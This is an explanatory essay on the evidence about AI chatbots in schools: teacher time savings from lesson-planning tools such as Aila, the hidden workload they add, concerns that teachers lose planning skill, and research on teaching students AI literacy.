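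The trial involved 464 teachers of children aged 7 to 11 in 108 schools, according to EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. Teachers with Aila spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, compared with three hours and 19 minutes for the control group. The 49-minute saving covers all subjects, so it is a better guide to a teacher's whole week than the 25 minutes in science. The control group could use other AI tools, which makes the comparison more realistic than one with teachers who had agreed to avoid AI. EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that the Aila group's materials were no worse than the control group's.

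Teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons, and *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?* (Hills and Henkel, 2026) attributes the whole saving to those lessons. A primary teacher who gives 25 lessons a week would use Aila for fewer than two, and each would have to save nearly half an hour to account for the saving. This is plausible if Aila replaced planning from scratch, the task Oak built it for. New teachers and those unsure of their subject benefited most, while experienced teachers often preferred to modify a plan they already had.

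Part of the saving may come from Oak's lessons rather than from AI. The researchers asked both groups not to look for new resources on Oak's website, but the Aila group could still reach Oak's lessons through Aila. If control teachers normally relied on that website, the trial slowed their preparation and overstated the time Aila saves.

Use of the tool declined during both trials. A fifth of the Aila group never opened it, and fewer than one in five said it had meaningfully changed their planning or teaching. The time saved could therefore shrink over a full year, as teachers go back to old habits or build up lessons they can reuse.

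### Why surveys report several hours

Teachers who estimate their own savings give much higher figures. In the Gallup survey behind the headline about six weeks a year, American teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them an average of 5.9 hours a week. Booth reports in *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant* that Oak's own research with about 60 teachers put Aila's saving at around three and a half hours a week, more than four times the figure from the trial.

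| Teachers | How researchers got the figure | Time saved per week |
|---|---|---|
| American teachers who use AI weekly | Teachers' estimates of time saved | 5.9 hours |
| About 60 teachers using Aila | Oak's qualitative research | About 3.5 hours |
| Primary teachers in the Aila trial | Diaries, compared with a control group | 49 minutes |
| Science teachers in the ChatGPT trial, Years 7 and 8 only | Diaries, compared with a control group | 25 minutes |

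Some of the gap comes from differences in what and whom they measured. Gallup's figure covers all of a teacher's work but only regular users, while the trials covered preparation and included teachers who hardly used the tool. A science teacher who saved time at the trial's rate across 20 hours of lessons would save 4 × 25.3 minutes, or about 1.7 hours, which is still less than a third of Gallup's figure.

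The rest of the difference probably comes from the survey question, which requires teachers to imagine how long the week would have taken without a chatbot. They may imagine doing the same work by hand. Suppose a teacher uses a chatbot to make a worksheet at three levels of difficulty in 10 minutes. By hand it would have taken 40, so she reports on the survey that she saved 30 minutes. But without the chatbot she would have spent two minutes photocopying last year's worksheet. Her class got a better worksheet, but she worked eight minutes longer, as a diary would show.

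Teachers can also credit the chatbot with changes that would have happened anyway. At the start of the ChatGPT trial, participating teachers reported spending about two hours a week preparing their Year 7 and 8 lessons. In the later weeks, even the control group spent 81.5 minutes. The questions asked at the two points differed slightly, and summer exams change teachers' timetables, but a teacher with ChatGPT who compared June with March might easily have claimed that it saved an hour.

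People in other jobs also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In 2025 the research organisation METR timed 16 experienced programmers doing some tasks with AI tools and some without. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. Better tools may have changed the 19% figure since, but that doesn't make people's estimates more reliable.

Diaries are also self-reports, but each teacher only has to remember how long the work took. The researchers then calculate the saving by comparing the groups.

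### Where the time goes

Teachers in the ChatGPT trial said they spent the saved time on other lesson planning, marking or administration, or worked less. NFER describes one who used ChatGPT to adapt the school's materials for a low-attaining class and thought students were getting "a better deal from the same planning time". This teacher saved no time but may have taught better.

Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, reports on a YouGov survey of 1,033 teachers in June 2026, which the education technology show Bett paid for. Illingworth (2026), in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It*, gives the figures for teachers who use AI. While 51% said it had reduced their workload, only 35% worked fewer hours, 55% worked the same hours and 4% worked more. At least 16% of users must therefore feel that their workload has fallen although their hours haven't. They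 may be doing less tedious work, they may no longer have to start from a blank page on Sunday evening, or they may be misjudging either their workload or their hours.

American teachers are fairly positive about how they use the time they save on preparation. Brenan reports that 64% of those who used AI said it gave them more time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. In *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*, Utecht (2026) reports that 7% in the same survey said AI had left them with less time. He adds that 85% of all educators said helping a student through something difficult makes them feel they matter a great deal, compared with 9% for paperwork. If a chatbot lets a teacher spend an hour with students instead of on paperwork, the change is well worth having, even though the teacher works the same hours. However, the survey relies on teachers' impressions, and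 nobody observed whether they spent more time with students.

The kind of work the chatbot takes over also matters. Learning First, an Australian education organisation, surveyed almost 3,400 teachers in New South Wales. Three quarters used AI to develop teaching resources, and the next most common use was administration. *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, a commentary on the results by a former Spanish teacher, argues that saving time on resources doesn't necessarily make teaching more productive, because deciding what to teach and in what order is skilled work. Having a chatbot lay out a worksheet the teacher has already thought through is a much safer way to save time.

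The time saved so far is small compared with a teacher's working week. Saving 49 minutes cuts a 50-hour week by less than 2%. Becky Francis, who heads the EEF, said AI was far from a "silver bullet" for workload. But half an hour may matter a good deal to a new teacher who is struggling to plan unfamiliar lessons and thinking of leaving.

### Added work

Critics argue that even these savings are partly an illusion, because AI shortens one task but creates others that nobody counts. Teachers have to learn the tools, check and correct their output, redesign assignments that a chatbot can now complete, and work out whether students wrote their own essays. Critics also argue that if any time is left over, managers expect teachers to do more work in it.

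The time recorded in the English diaries already includes much of the checking, because correcting a quiz is part of preparing a lesson. The savings of 25 and 49 minutes are therefore what remained after that checking, but they don't show whether teachers checked enough. Poet and Aston report that teachers who were less confident in the subject saved more time, and warn that checking may take these teachers longer. ChatGPT may have given them explanations they would otherwise have had to look up, but they may also have missed errors that a specialist would have spent time fixing. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

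The AI drafts at Princeton slightly lengthened the teaching assistants' grading, though students got more comments in return.

The main result of the ChatGPT trial excludes the first five weeks, so it mostly leaves out the time teachers spent learning the tool. That time soon becomes negligible for a teacher who uses the same chatbot for years, but it matters more if the school changes products every September.

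The diaries left out marking, so they also missed the time teachers spend on suspected cheating. Kenney reports that most secondary teachers in the YouGov survey think they have graded AI-generated work. Software designed to detect it can add to teachers' workload. In January 2023 OpenAI released a detector that wrongly labelled 9% of human-written text as AI-generated in its own tests, and withdrew it that July. At that rate, a teacher with 120 human-written essays would have about 11 false alarms to investigate. Newer detectors are more accurate, but a flag isn't proof, so the teacher still has to talk to the student.

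The best measure of these new tasks comes from Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's survey of 25,000 workers in Denmark in 2023 and 2024, which covered 11 occupations, including teaching. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. About 8% of workers, including some who didn't use chatbots, said that chatbots had created new tasks for them. Some teachers, for example, now had to check homework for signs of ChatGPT. Employers' records showed no significant change in working hours in any occupation. But teachers do much of their preparation at home, so those records could miss some of the time they save.

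### Rising expectations

When a task gets quicker, people often start to do more of it. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan described how washing machines made laundry much easier, but families began to expect clean clothes more often, so housewives' working hours barely fell. The same could happen to teachers. A head teacher who learns that a worksheet takes five minutes to make may ask for three versions of each one. Parents who have received one personal report may expect one every month.

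Utecht therefore argues that school leaders have to protect the time AI frees. TechRadar reads the YouGov figures as a sign that other work is already filling it. That may be right, but the survey doesn't show who chose that work. A teacher who uses a spare half hour to plan a better experiment hasn't lost the time, unlike one who has to fill in another form. So far, the evidence that managers are deliberately raising their demands is mostly anecdotal.

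Schools could find out fairly easily what happens to the time teachers save. Illingworth suggests that teachers keep a two-week record of where it went. A record of all working time, including marking and emails, would be more informative than another estimate of the time saved. The EEF's next trial, described in *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, will again collect diaries of planning time, from college teachers between February and May 2027. The researchers also plan to observe lessons, which should improve on ranking worksheets, but the diaries will still leave out most of a teacher's week.

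### Which costs come from adoption

Teachers who adopt chatbots can reply that much of the added work would exist anyway, because students use ChatGPT whether or not their teachers do. A teacher who refuses to use chatbots still has to redesign assignments and investigate suspicious essays.

Suppose a teacher saves 49 minutes a week by planning with a chatbot, and spends an hour a week dealing with homework that AI may have written. AI has lengthened her week by 11 minutes, so she might reasonably resent it. But if she stopped planning with a chatbot, she would still spend that hour on homework, and her week would be 49 minutes longer. When she decides whether to use a chatbot, only the work that using it adds should count against it, which here is learning the tool and checking its output.

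The reply is weaker when students use the chatbot too. A teacher who assigns work with one may have to read the conversations, settle disputes about what was allowed, and help students who can't log in. If her approval persuades more of them to use ChatGPT at home, some of the work of policing that use also results from her decision. The reply also doesn't cover pressure from managers. If most of a department plans with chatbots and the head expects more from everyone as a result, a colleague who plans by hand has to meet those expectations without the time saving. Each teacher could then be right to adopt chatbots, even if the whole staff ended up working as many hours as before.

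## Deskilling: what teachers lose when a chatbot prepares the lesson

In the English trials, researchers timed teachers' preparation and ranked their worksheets, but they did not test whether the teachers' own skills had changed. Critics worry that a teacher who spends half an hour less on planning gets less practice at it, and that after some years she will plan and teach less well. They call this deskilling, which means losing a professional skill, or failing to acquire it, because a tool or script takes over the work that builds it.

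### Machinists and scripted lessons

The idea of deskilling comes from studies of factories. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, who had trained as a coppersmith, argued that managers make labour cheaper by separating the planning of a job from its execution. A skilled machinist used to read a drawing, choose the order of the cuts and set the machine. After factories bought automatically controlled machines, a programmer in an office made those choices, and the machinist loaded the metal and watched for faults. Later researchers found workshops where machinists had learned to write the programs themselves, so the new machines didn't always take the planning away from them.

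Michael Apple, an education scholar at the University of Wisconsin, applied the argument to schools in the early 1980s. He described commercial curriculum packages that supplied the objectives, the materials, the teacher's lines and the tests. Teachers who used them made fewer decisions about what to teach and spent more time moving pupils through the package and recording results. Apple thought they were losing skill in planning and gaining skill in managing pupils, and he called the gain reskilling. He was mainly concerned with who controls teachers' work, and he held publishers and state authorities responsible.

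A teacher who asks a chatbot for a lesson plan can change every line, unlike one who is required to follow a script. But if she accepts the plan as written, she still hands over the decisions Apple cared about, such as which example comes first.

### Lost, never learned or left unused

Suppose a school's chatbot stops working for a month. One teacher, who planned lessons by hand for 20 years and then with the chatbot for five, finds that she is slow and has forgotten which examples work. A newly qualified colleague has only planned with the chatbot and doesn't know how to begin. A third teacher, who used it for an occasional worksheet, plans as well as ever. The first has lost a skill, the second never acquired it, and the third still has it but sometimes chose not to use it. Only the first two are cases of deskilling, but all three would be counted alike in a survey of whether teachers plan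 with AI.

Research on doctors suggests that skilled people can get worse at a task after they start using AI for it. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, their 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of examinations. Afterwards they found them in about 22% of the examinations they did without AI. The comparison was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

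Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Pilots who kept thinking about the flight while the autopilot flew seemed to retain these skills better. If teachers are similar, reading a chatbot's plan critically may preserve more skill than just printing it.

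### One fractions lesson, planned twice

The skill at issue is mostly what the psychologist Lee Shulman called pedagogical content knowledge in the 1980s, which means knowing how to teach a particular subject, including which mistakes students typically make and which examples help. *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) describes it as combining knowledge of the subject with knowledge of how to teach, which lets a teacher organise and adapt material for particular learners. A mathematician can understand fractions perfectly without knowing which mistakes ten-year-olds tend to make with them.

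Suppose a teacher is preparing a first lesson on adding fractions with different denominators. Planning without a chatbot, she considers starting with 1/2 + 1/4, because children can picture it. Then she notices that this requires changing only one fraction (1/2 becomes 2/4), so children may get stuck on 1/2 + 1/3, where both have to change. She decides to teach both examples in that order and spend longer on the second.

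To end the lesson she chooses 1/3 + 1/4 and works out what children are likely to write. A child who adds the tops and the bottoms will write 2/7. A child who finds the common bottom number, 12, but forgets to change the tops will write 2/12. The right answer is 7/12. When she walks round the room, she will know from each wrong answer what mistake the child made.

Now suppose she asks a chatbot for the lesson. In under a minute she has an objective, a worked example, a worksheet and a final question. A current model will probably list common mistakes too, perhaps including both of these. She skims the plan, changes a name in a word problem and prints it. The class gets a reasonable lesson. But when a child writes 2/12, she may mark it wrong without seeing how the child got it, and next year she will know no more about that mistake than she does now.

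Four claims turn this example into a general argument:

1. Good teaching depends on pedagogical content knowledge.
2. Teachers build this knowledge, and keep it up, largely by planning lessons.
3. A chatbot can do the planning, and teachers will let it.
4. Knowledge that teachers don't use fades or never forms.

If all four are true, teaching could get worse over the years even if every chatbot plan were as good as the plan it replaced.

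There is good evidence that pedagogical content knowledge matters. Philip Sadler and colleagues (2013) gave American middle-school science teachers the same multiple-choice questions as their students and asked them to predict the students' most common wrong answer. On questions with a popular wrong answer, students learned more from teachers who could predict it than from teachers who knew only the right one.

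The claim about planning is plausible but much less certain. Paul Kirschner, a Dutch educational psychologist, argues in *Efficient ≠ Good* that choosing examples, anticipating misconceptions and sequencing explanations are the central part of teaching, and that teachers come to understand their subject and their students by doing this work. He makes the same objection to relying on a colleague's preparation. His reasoning resembles the case for retrieval practice. But teachers also learn from marking, from colleagues and from lessons that go badly. Richard Murphy and colleagues (2017) tested Lesson Study, in which teachers plan, observe and revise lessons together, in English primary schools and found no improvement in pupils' maths or reading scores. Some comparison schools were already doing something similar, which may have hidden a benefit.

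Much lesson planning also involves little thought. In *Shiksha Copilot*, Varuvel Dennison et al. (2025) studied government-school teachers in the Indian state of Karnataka who had to submit lesson plans for official records. Authorities had long insisted on handwritten plans so that teachers would engage with the content rather than copy plans circulating online. One teacher complained that "all the time goes into writing lesson plans". A chatbot that does this paperwork takes away very little practice in teaching.

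### Ten weeks with a GPT-4o assistant

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports the best test of what happens to students when a chatbot helps their teachers prepare. The trial took place in spring 2025 in 14 schools of a private chain in Turkey, with 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12. The researchers randomly assigned 85 whole subject teams because colleagues share materials.

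Some teams carried on as usual. Others got a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o and had access to a library of official curriculum materials. A third group got the same chatbot and weekly emails about how much they were using it. *The Classroom AI Reality Check* lists the chatbot's ready-made settings for planning, homework, exams, misconceptions, feedback and adapting work for different students. All the teachers with the chatbot had an hour's training.

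Students whose teachers had the chatbot reported 0.11 SD less intrinsic motivation, meaning they found their courses less enjoyable, interesting and important. This would move an average student to about the 46th percentile. Walker and colleagues note that nobody had told the students their teachers were using AI, so they weren't simply reacting to being told about it. Their confidence also fell, though the average effect was less certain.

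Exam scores did not change significantly on average, but among students of lower-performing teachers, scores fell by 0.129 SD and confidence fell by 0.183 SD. Scores did not reliably fall among students of stronger teachers, and may have risen slightly. The exams were external, so differences in how strictly teachers marked can't explain these results.

Sungu suspects that teachers used the chatbot as a crutch. About two thirds of their conversations were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams, while 16% concerned misconceptions, feedback or adapting work. The median conversation contained two messages from the teacher. Sungu told Barshay that stronger teachers may treat the output as a first draft, while weaker ones use it largely unchanged. He also thinks generated material lacks the teacher's "personal voice", which could explain why students were bored even where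 scores did not fall.

A short conversation is weak evidence of careless planning, however, because a teacher may ask for a worksheet, request an easier version, and then spend half an hour rewriting it in Word. Short exchanges were also common on SchoolAI, an American platform. *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, by Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues, examined more than 150,000 messages that about 4,400 teachers sent there in October 2024, when the platform used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most threads contained fewer than ten messages from the teacher, and just over half of all messages asked the chatbot to make something. These findings fit the claim that teachers let chatbots do the work, but they don't show how much work the teachers did afterwards.

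### What the Turkish trial leaves open

Sungu and colleagues did not observe lessons or examine the materials that teachers made with the chatbot, so nobody knows whether or how the lessons were worse. Control teachers could use any other AI tool, and some used ChatGPT, so the trial compares this chatbot and its training with whatever teachers would otherwise have done. Sungu thinks the results therefore understate the risk. That would be true if control teachers' own use of AI was also harming their students, which the trial can't show.

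The researchers identified lower-performing teachers by comparing their students' earlier results with those of other teachers' students in the same department. This is a reasonable proxy, but schools don't always divide students evenly. If some teachers had more of the weaker students, the loss of 0.129 SD may partly reflect how those students respond to AI-made material, rather than how their teachers used it.

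The exam scores were also bunched near the top, which makes differences between strong students hard to detect. Sungu and colleagues didn't measure motivation and confidence before the trial, so they couldn't check that the groups started at the same level. With 85 teams, random assignment makes large starting differences unlikely, but it could still leave one as small as 0.11 SD.

Above all, the trial measured students' outcomes, not teachers' skills. Ten weeks is hardly long enough for an experienced teacher to forget how to plan. If the chatbot caused the losses, it was probably because the lessons it helped with suited the class less well, and the harm might disappear as soon as teachers went back to their old way of planning. To show deskilling, researchers would have to take the chatbot away, as in the unassisted test for students, and compare the lessons of teachers who had used it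 with those of teachers who hadn't.

Two further results could be signs of longer-term harm. Students' motivation fell more when their teachers had used AI heavily before the trial, and those teachers also became more pessimistic about whether AI helps students learn. They may already have lost some skill, or they may just have used the new chatbot for more of their lessons.

### Suggestions during the lesson

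With a different kind of tool, weaker teachers benefited most. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested software that suggests replies to human tutors as they chat online with students. When a student made a mistake in maths, the tutor could press a button to see three possible replies, based on the reasoning of experienced teachers, and then edit them, ask for new ones or ignore them. The software used a GPT-4-generation language model.

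The trial ran for about seven weeks in spring 2024, with 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 in a district in the southern United States. The researchers randomly chose which tutors got the software. Students had to pass a short quiz to move on to the next topic, and they passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the software, compared with 62% for other tutors. Among lower-rated tutors, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, which brought their students level with those of higher-rated tutors without the software. Less experienced tutors also gained more than average.

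Wang and colleagues estimate that using the software in a session raised the pass rate by 14 points. Since access raised it by 4 points, tutors must have used the software in about three in ten sessions (4 / 14). Tutors with access asked students to explain their reasoning more often and gave less generic praise. The students did not do significantly better on the end-of-year test, though most of them had only occasionally met with a tutor who had the software.

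The two trials differ in many ways, and any of the differences could account for the opposite results.

| | Turkish trial | Tutor CoPilot trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the tool | Classroom teachers, all responsible for their own lessons | Online maths tutors, working through a set sequence of topics |
| Main output | Lecture notes, homework and exams | A few sentences in reply to one mistake |
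| When they used it | Mostly before the lesson | During the session |
| What measured students' success | External exams | A short quiz in the same session |
| Effect for weaker teachers or tutors | Scores 0.129 SD lower | Pass rate 9 points higher |

A tutor can judge a two-sentence hint almost at once because the student's mistake is on the screen. Judging a week's homework means imagining how thirty students will respond to it, which weaker teachers find hard. The suggestions also replaced poor responses, since tutors at this company often sent stock replies such as "Please try again", whereas the Turkish teachers may have given up materials that suited their classes. Walker and colleagues also point to differences in the tasks and in the expertise each tool demanded, but note that the two trials don't isolate which factors mattered.

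Wang and colleagues say that their software builds tutors' skills, but they didn't test this, and they leave the question of how much novices retain to future research. If the software teaches tutors to ask better questions, they should keep asking them after it is switched off, but if it only supplies the questions, they will go back to replies like "Please try again". Tutors still chose which reply to send, so they got some practice in judging replies but not in thinking of them.

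### Textbooks and other people's plans

Teachers were using other people's lessons long before chatbots, including textbooks, worksheets bought online and colleagues' slides, and few people accuse them of having lost their skill. Apple made a similar accusation, but the evidence on students is fairly favourable to ready-made lessons.

Kirabo Jackson and Alexey Makarin (2018) randomly gave some American middle-school maths teachers access to a collection of high-quality online lessons. The lessons raised students' scores by a little under 0.1 SD when teachers also had online support for using them. Weaker teachers' students gained the most, probably because the lessons replaced parts of the job that those teachers did badly. Guthrie Gray-Lobe, Michael Kremer and colleagues (2022) found large gains even where teachers followed detailed scripts on a tablet, at a chain of cheap private schools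 in Kenya. Primary pupils who won a scholarship by lottery were nearly a year of schooling ahead after two years. The schools differed from others in more than their scripts, so the scripts may not explain the whole gain.

These results weaken the strongest form of the deskilling argument, since students did well when somebody else planned their lessons. Neither group of researchers tested the teachers without the materials, so the results don't show whether the teachers kept their own skills. But a head teacher in a school with many untrained staff might reasonably accept some loss of planning skill in exchange for much better lessons.

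Experts write a textbook and can revise it after thousands of classes have used it, and weak and strong teachers get the same pages. A chatbot writes a new plan for each request, so the plan's quality depends more on what the teacher asks for and notices. In Jackson and Makarin's trial, weaker teachers could rely on the lessons without judging them, which may be why ready-made lessons narrowed the gap between teachers there, while the chatbot in Turkey widened it.

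### How good the plans are

Losing some planning skill would matter less if chatbots consistently wrote better plans than teachers, but studies so far suggest that chatbots' plans are about as good as teachers' own, or slightly worse. In the English trial with GPT-3.5, the panel saw no difference in quality, but teachers had already edited the materials it judged.

*An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) describes a five-week maths unit in which one group learned from AI-generated plans and another from plans written by teachers. Both groups improved by a similar amount on a 25-question test, and their final scores did not differ significantly. The review concludes that the AI plans were at least as effective, but the study was too small to support that conclusion.

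*GenAITEd Ghana* (2026) reports that raters in music education had trouble telling AI lesson plans from human ones but still rated the human plans higher for quality. The raters looked for specific detail and signs that the writer knew a classroom. A chatbot can produce as much specific detail about fractions as anyone, but it can't account for the class having missed last Thursday's lesson unless the teacher tells it.

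Better models have probably improved the plans since these studies, and the models may well predict pupils' errors better than a new teacher can. But a better plan is also easier to accept without reading, so it could add to concerns about teachers losing skills while easing concerns about the quality of the next lesson.

### The chatbot as a coach

Teachers can also use a chatbot to learn. A history teacher on SchoolAI asked how a cotton broker made money, and presumably learned something about the subject. Requests for information about curriculum and content were the largest single category in Leiva and colleagues' data, although requests to make things outnumbered all requests for information. *Teachers who leverage AI for guidance and lesson plans feel more effective* (Keppler and Snyder, 2024) found that the teachers who reported a benefit used AI both for materials and for advice on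 how to teach. These teachers may not have been more effective, though, and teachers who seek advice may be keener to improve anyway.

Oak National Academy makes a similar case for Aila, its lesson-planning chatbot. In *How is Aila impacting teacher lesson planning practices, workload and expertise?*, Benton (2025) reports that over half of the teachers Oak surveyed said Aila made them think differently about planning, for example by prompting them to include common misconceptions. Oak built Aila, and its survey covered people who had already chosen to use it. Few teachers in the later randomised trial said the same. Drawing on that trial, the EEF warned schools to consider whether a tool encourages teachers to hand over planning completely, and how that might affect their expertise.

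There is better evidence for software that comments on a teacher's own teaching. Walker and colleagues report a trial of TeachFX, which analyses recordings of lessons, with 369 American maths and science teachers. Over five months, automated feedback led them to ask 20% more questions that probe students' thinking, though students did not talk or reason noticeably more. In another trial, with 414 instructors on an online platform, automated feedback led instructors to build on students' ideas 10% more often and to talk slightly less. The teachers in both trials still taught the lessons themselves and got feedback afterwards, so they kept the practice that Kirschner worries about losing. Neither tool was a chatbot, but a chatbot could give similar comments on a draft lesson plan.

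### Trainees

Trainees have the most to lose, because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. They may also be the most tempted to use a chatbot. Tes' *Oak’s AI tool cuts planning time but mixed views on effectiveness* (2026) reports that newer teachers in the Aila trial were more likely than experienced colleagues to create lesson plans with the tool. However, a new teacher struggling to plan five lessons may learn less from planning them all badly than from adapting five decent ones.

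There is almost no direct evidence on whether planning with a chatbot slows trainees' development. The 52 studies in Walker and colleagues' collection include two small German trials with student teachers, but one was about refining a research question and the other about analysing physics data. The evidence on trainees' own planning comes mostly from what they and their lecturers say. One university teacher educator told Oak that she lets Aila produce the basic ideas and has trainees critique whether the plan suits their class. The exercise is sensible if the trainees know enough to find the faults.

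A proper test would be fairly easy to design. A university could randomly assign half of its trainees to plan with a chatbot for a year while the others planned without one. All the trainees would then plan and teach a lesson unaided, and researchers would compare their teaching. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) describes established measures, including written classroom scenarios, observation, and interviews about what teachers think their students already know and are likely to misunderstand. An interviewer could ask the fractions teacher, for instance, which wrong answers she expects to 1/3 + 1/4.

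### Keeping part of the work

Some teachers already divide planning in a way that protects their judgement. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan. Nine accepted drafts or substantial help from AI with lesson plans, but none let it write the learning objectives. Teachers mostly delegated work that they could check against something outside the chatbot, such as a textbook or a marking scheme. Checking required subject knowledge and time, and private schools gave teachers more support for it than government schools did. Farooq and colleagues relied on teachers' own accounts and did not observe them at work.

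Chatbots may not make up for weak teaching, because a teacher needs some of the missing expertise to see what is wrong with a chatbot's lesson plan. For teachers who lack that expertise, vetted lessons and narrow suggestions look safer than a chatbot that will write anything on request, since both have raised results most for weaker teachers in randomised trials.

The fractions teacher could choose her two examples and write down the wrong answers she expects, then ask the chatbot for a worksheet and compare the student mistakes it predicts with her own list. She would probably still save time, though less than by asking for the whole lesson. Sungu says in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* that he uses AI to make interactive games and polls for his university classes. The examples and numbers often don't make sense, and correcting them takes up the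 time he would have saved.

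## Arguments from the aims of education

Some arguments for and against teaching with chatbots do not depend on whether trials find learning gains. One teacher may adopt a chatbot because she expects her students to use such programs all their lives and thinks they should learn to do so well. Another may refuse because he believes that children should learn from people. Both positions still rely on claims that researchers have begun to test.

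### Learning to work with AI

The first teacher's reasoning has three steps:

1. Students will study and work with chatbots as adults.
2. Using a chatbot well is a skill, and students don't pick it up just by using one.
3. Teachers can teach that skill if they bring chatbots into their classes.

Few people doubt the first claim. *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026) describes engineering students in India who take hiring tests that largely exclude AI, then join workplaces that expect them to use it. These students need to be able to work both with and without a chatbot.

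Educators call the skill AI literacy. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) uses Duri Long and Brian Magerko's 2020 definition, which covers understanding how AI works, evaluating it critically, and communicating and collaborating with it. For example, a student in a history lesson might ask a chatbot for the causes of the First World War, notice that the answer hardly mentions the Balkans, and look up a date that seems wrong.

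Everyday chatbot use doesn't seem to teach students how to write prompts that support learning. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* reports a trial in which 431 first-year programming students in Canada wrote prompts meant to make a chatbot help a classmate learn instead of giving the answer. Their initial prompts earned 24% of the available marks, though partly because the marking scheme rewarded things they had no reason to include, such as giving the chatbot a role.

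Students who read a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor gained 8 percentage points, while those who spent about 37 minutes choosing and writing the parts of a good prompt gained 51. When students were tested six weeks later on paper, without a chatbot, the gains were 6 and 24 points. Their final exam scores in programming were 67% and 71%, a difference that could be due to chance. Every group got at least the reminder, so the trial can't show whether the teaching improved exam scores compared with no teaching.

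If students can learn the basics in an hour or two, AI literacy justifies a few lessons with a chatbot but gives little reason for a year of homework with one. A teacher can also put a chatbot's answer on the board and have the class look for mistakes, so that no student has to log in.

### What short lessons change

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop with French students aged 13 to 15. The students learned how language models work and fail, and practised judging and improving prompts. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

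When students used one of the poor prompts, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their final answers scored slightly higher, 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3. The students still had the chatbot while they wrote, so these scores measure their performance with it. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 students from the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

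Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a solution from GPT-4o. Half of the solutions were wrong. Some students had first read a text about how ChatGPT works and its limitations, which took about four minutes. Reading it did not reduce their over-reliance on the wrong solutions.

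The students who had read the text accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, and the others accepted 56%, a difference that may be due to chance. But those who had read it also rejected 37% of the correct solutions, compared with 19% in the other group. They had become more suspicious of ChatGPT without becoming better at judging it. A trial with 36 students is weak evidence about AI literacy lessons in general, but it shows that warning students about errors is different from teaching them to find errors.

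Advice on how to study with a chatbot has also had disappointing results. Contractor and Reyes summarise an experiment in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham learned some Esperanto. Students who had ChatGPT and brief written guidance on using it to learn scored 0.12 standard deviations lower on an unassisted exam than students who could only browse the web, although the difference was not statistically significant.

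### Whether checking can come before knowledge

Critics of the AI literacy argument reply that the most important part of AI literacy is judging whether an answer is right, which takes knowledge of the subject. Students who rely on chatbots before they have that knowledge may never acquire it, and would then be unable to check the chatbots' answers.

The first half of this reply has good support. In the Estonian experiment, students rejected a wrong solution from ChatGPT 69 times and then chose from four possible answers. They chose correctly 22 times, compared with about 17 expected from guessing. Many of them evidently doubted ChatGPT without knowing what was wrong.

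University students also miss errors in their own field. *VArsity* (2025) describes a power engineering class in which 30 students analysed a solution by OpenAI's o1 model that contained three errors. Eleven students found all three and seven found none. One student solved the problem independently, got the same wrong answer as the chatbot, and didn't know what to do next.

Some kinds of checking need less expertise, such as finding out whether a cited article exists. According to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students catch errors of this sort but tend to miss flawed reasoning, especially outside their own subjects. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of students endorsed verifying a chatbot's answers, but fewer reported getting better at judging accuracy. Similarly, *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*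 (2025) found that demonstrations helped people learning data science write clearer prompts, but the learners still struggled to evaluate the output, and technical experience was the best predictor of their success.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) provides the best evidence for a separate AI skill. In the study, 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, studied language models for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final test and the other group 48%, a gain of about 0.3 SD. The size of the gain depended on what Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, which is skill in writing prompts and in filtering, verifying and refining the replies. It did not depend reliably on students' grades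 or prior knowledge.

This result is weaker evidence against the critics than it seems. The measure combines several abilities, so it can't show that checking was the one that helped. The students were also studying language models, so skill with a chatbot was partly knowledge of the subject. The paper describes the measure inconsistently, once as a self-assessment in a survey and later as something the researchers inferred from students' behaviour. Twenty people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, which makes the final scores harder to compare.

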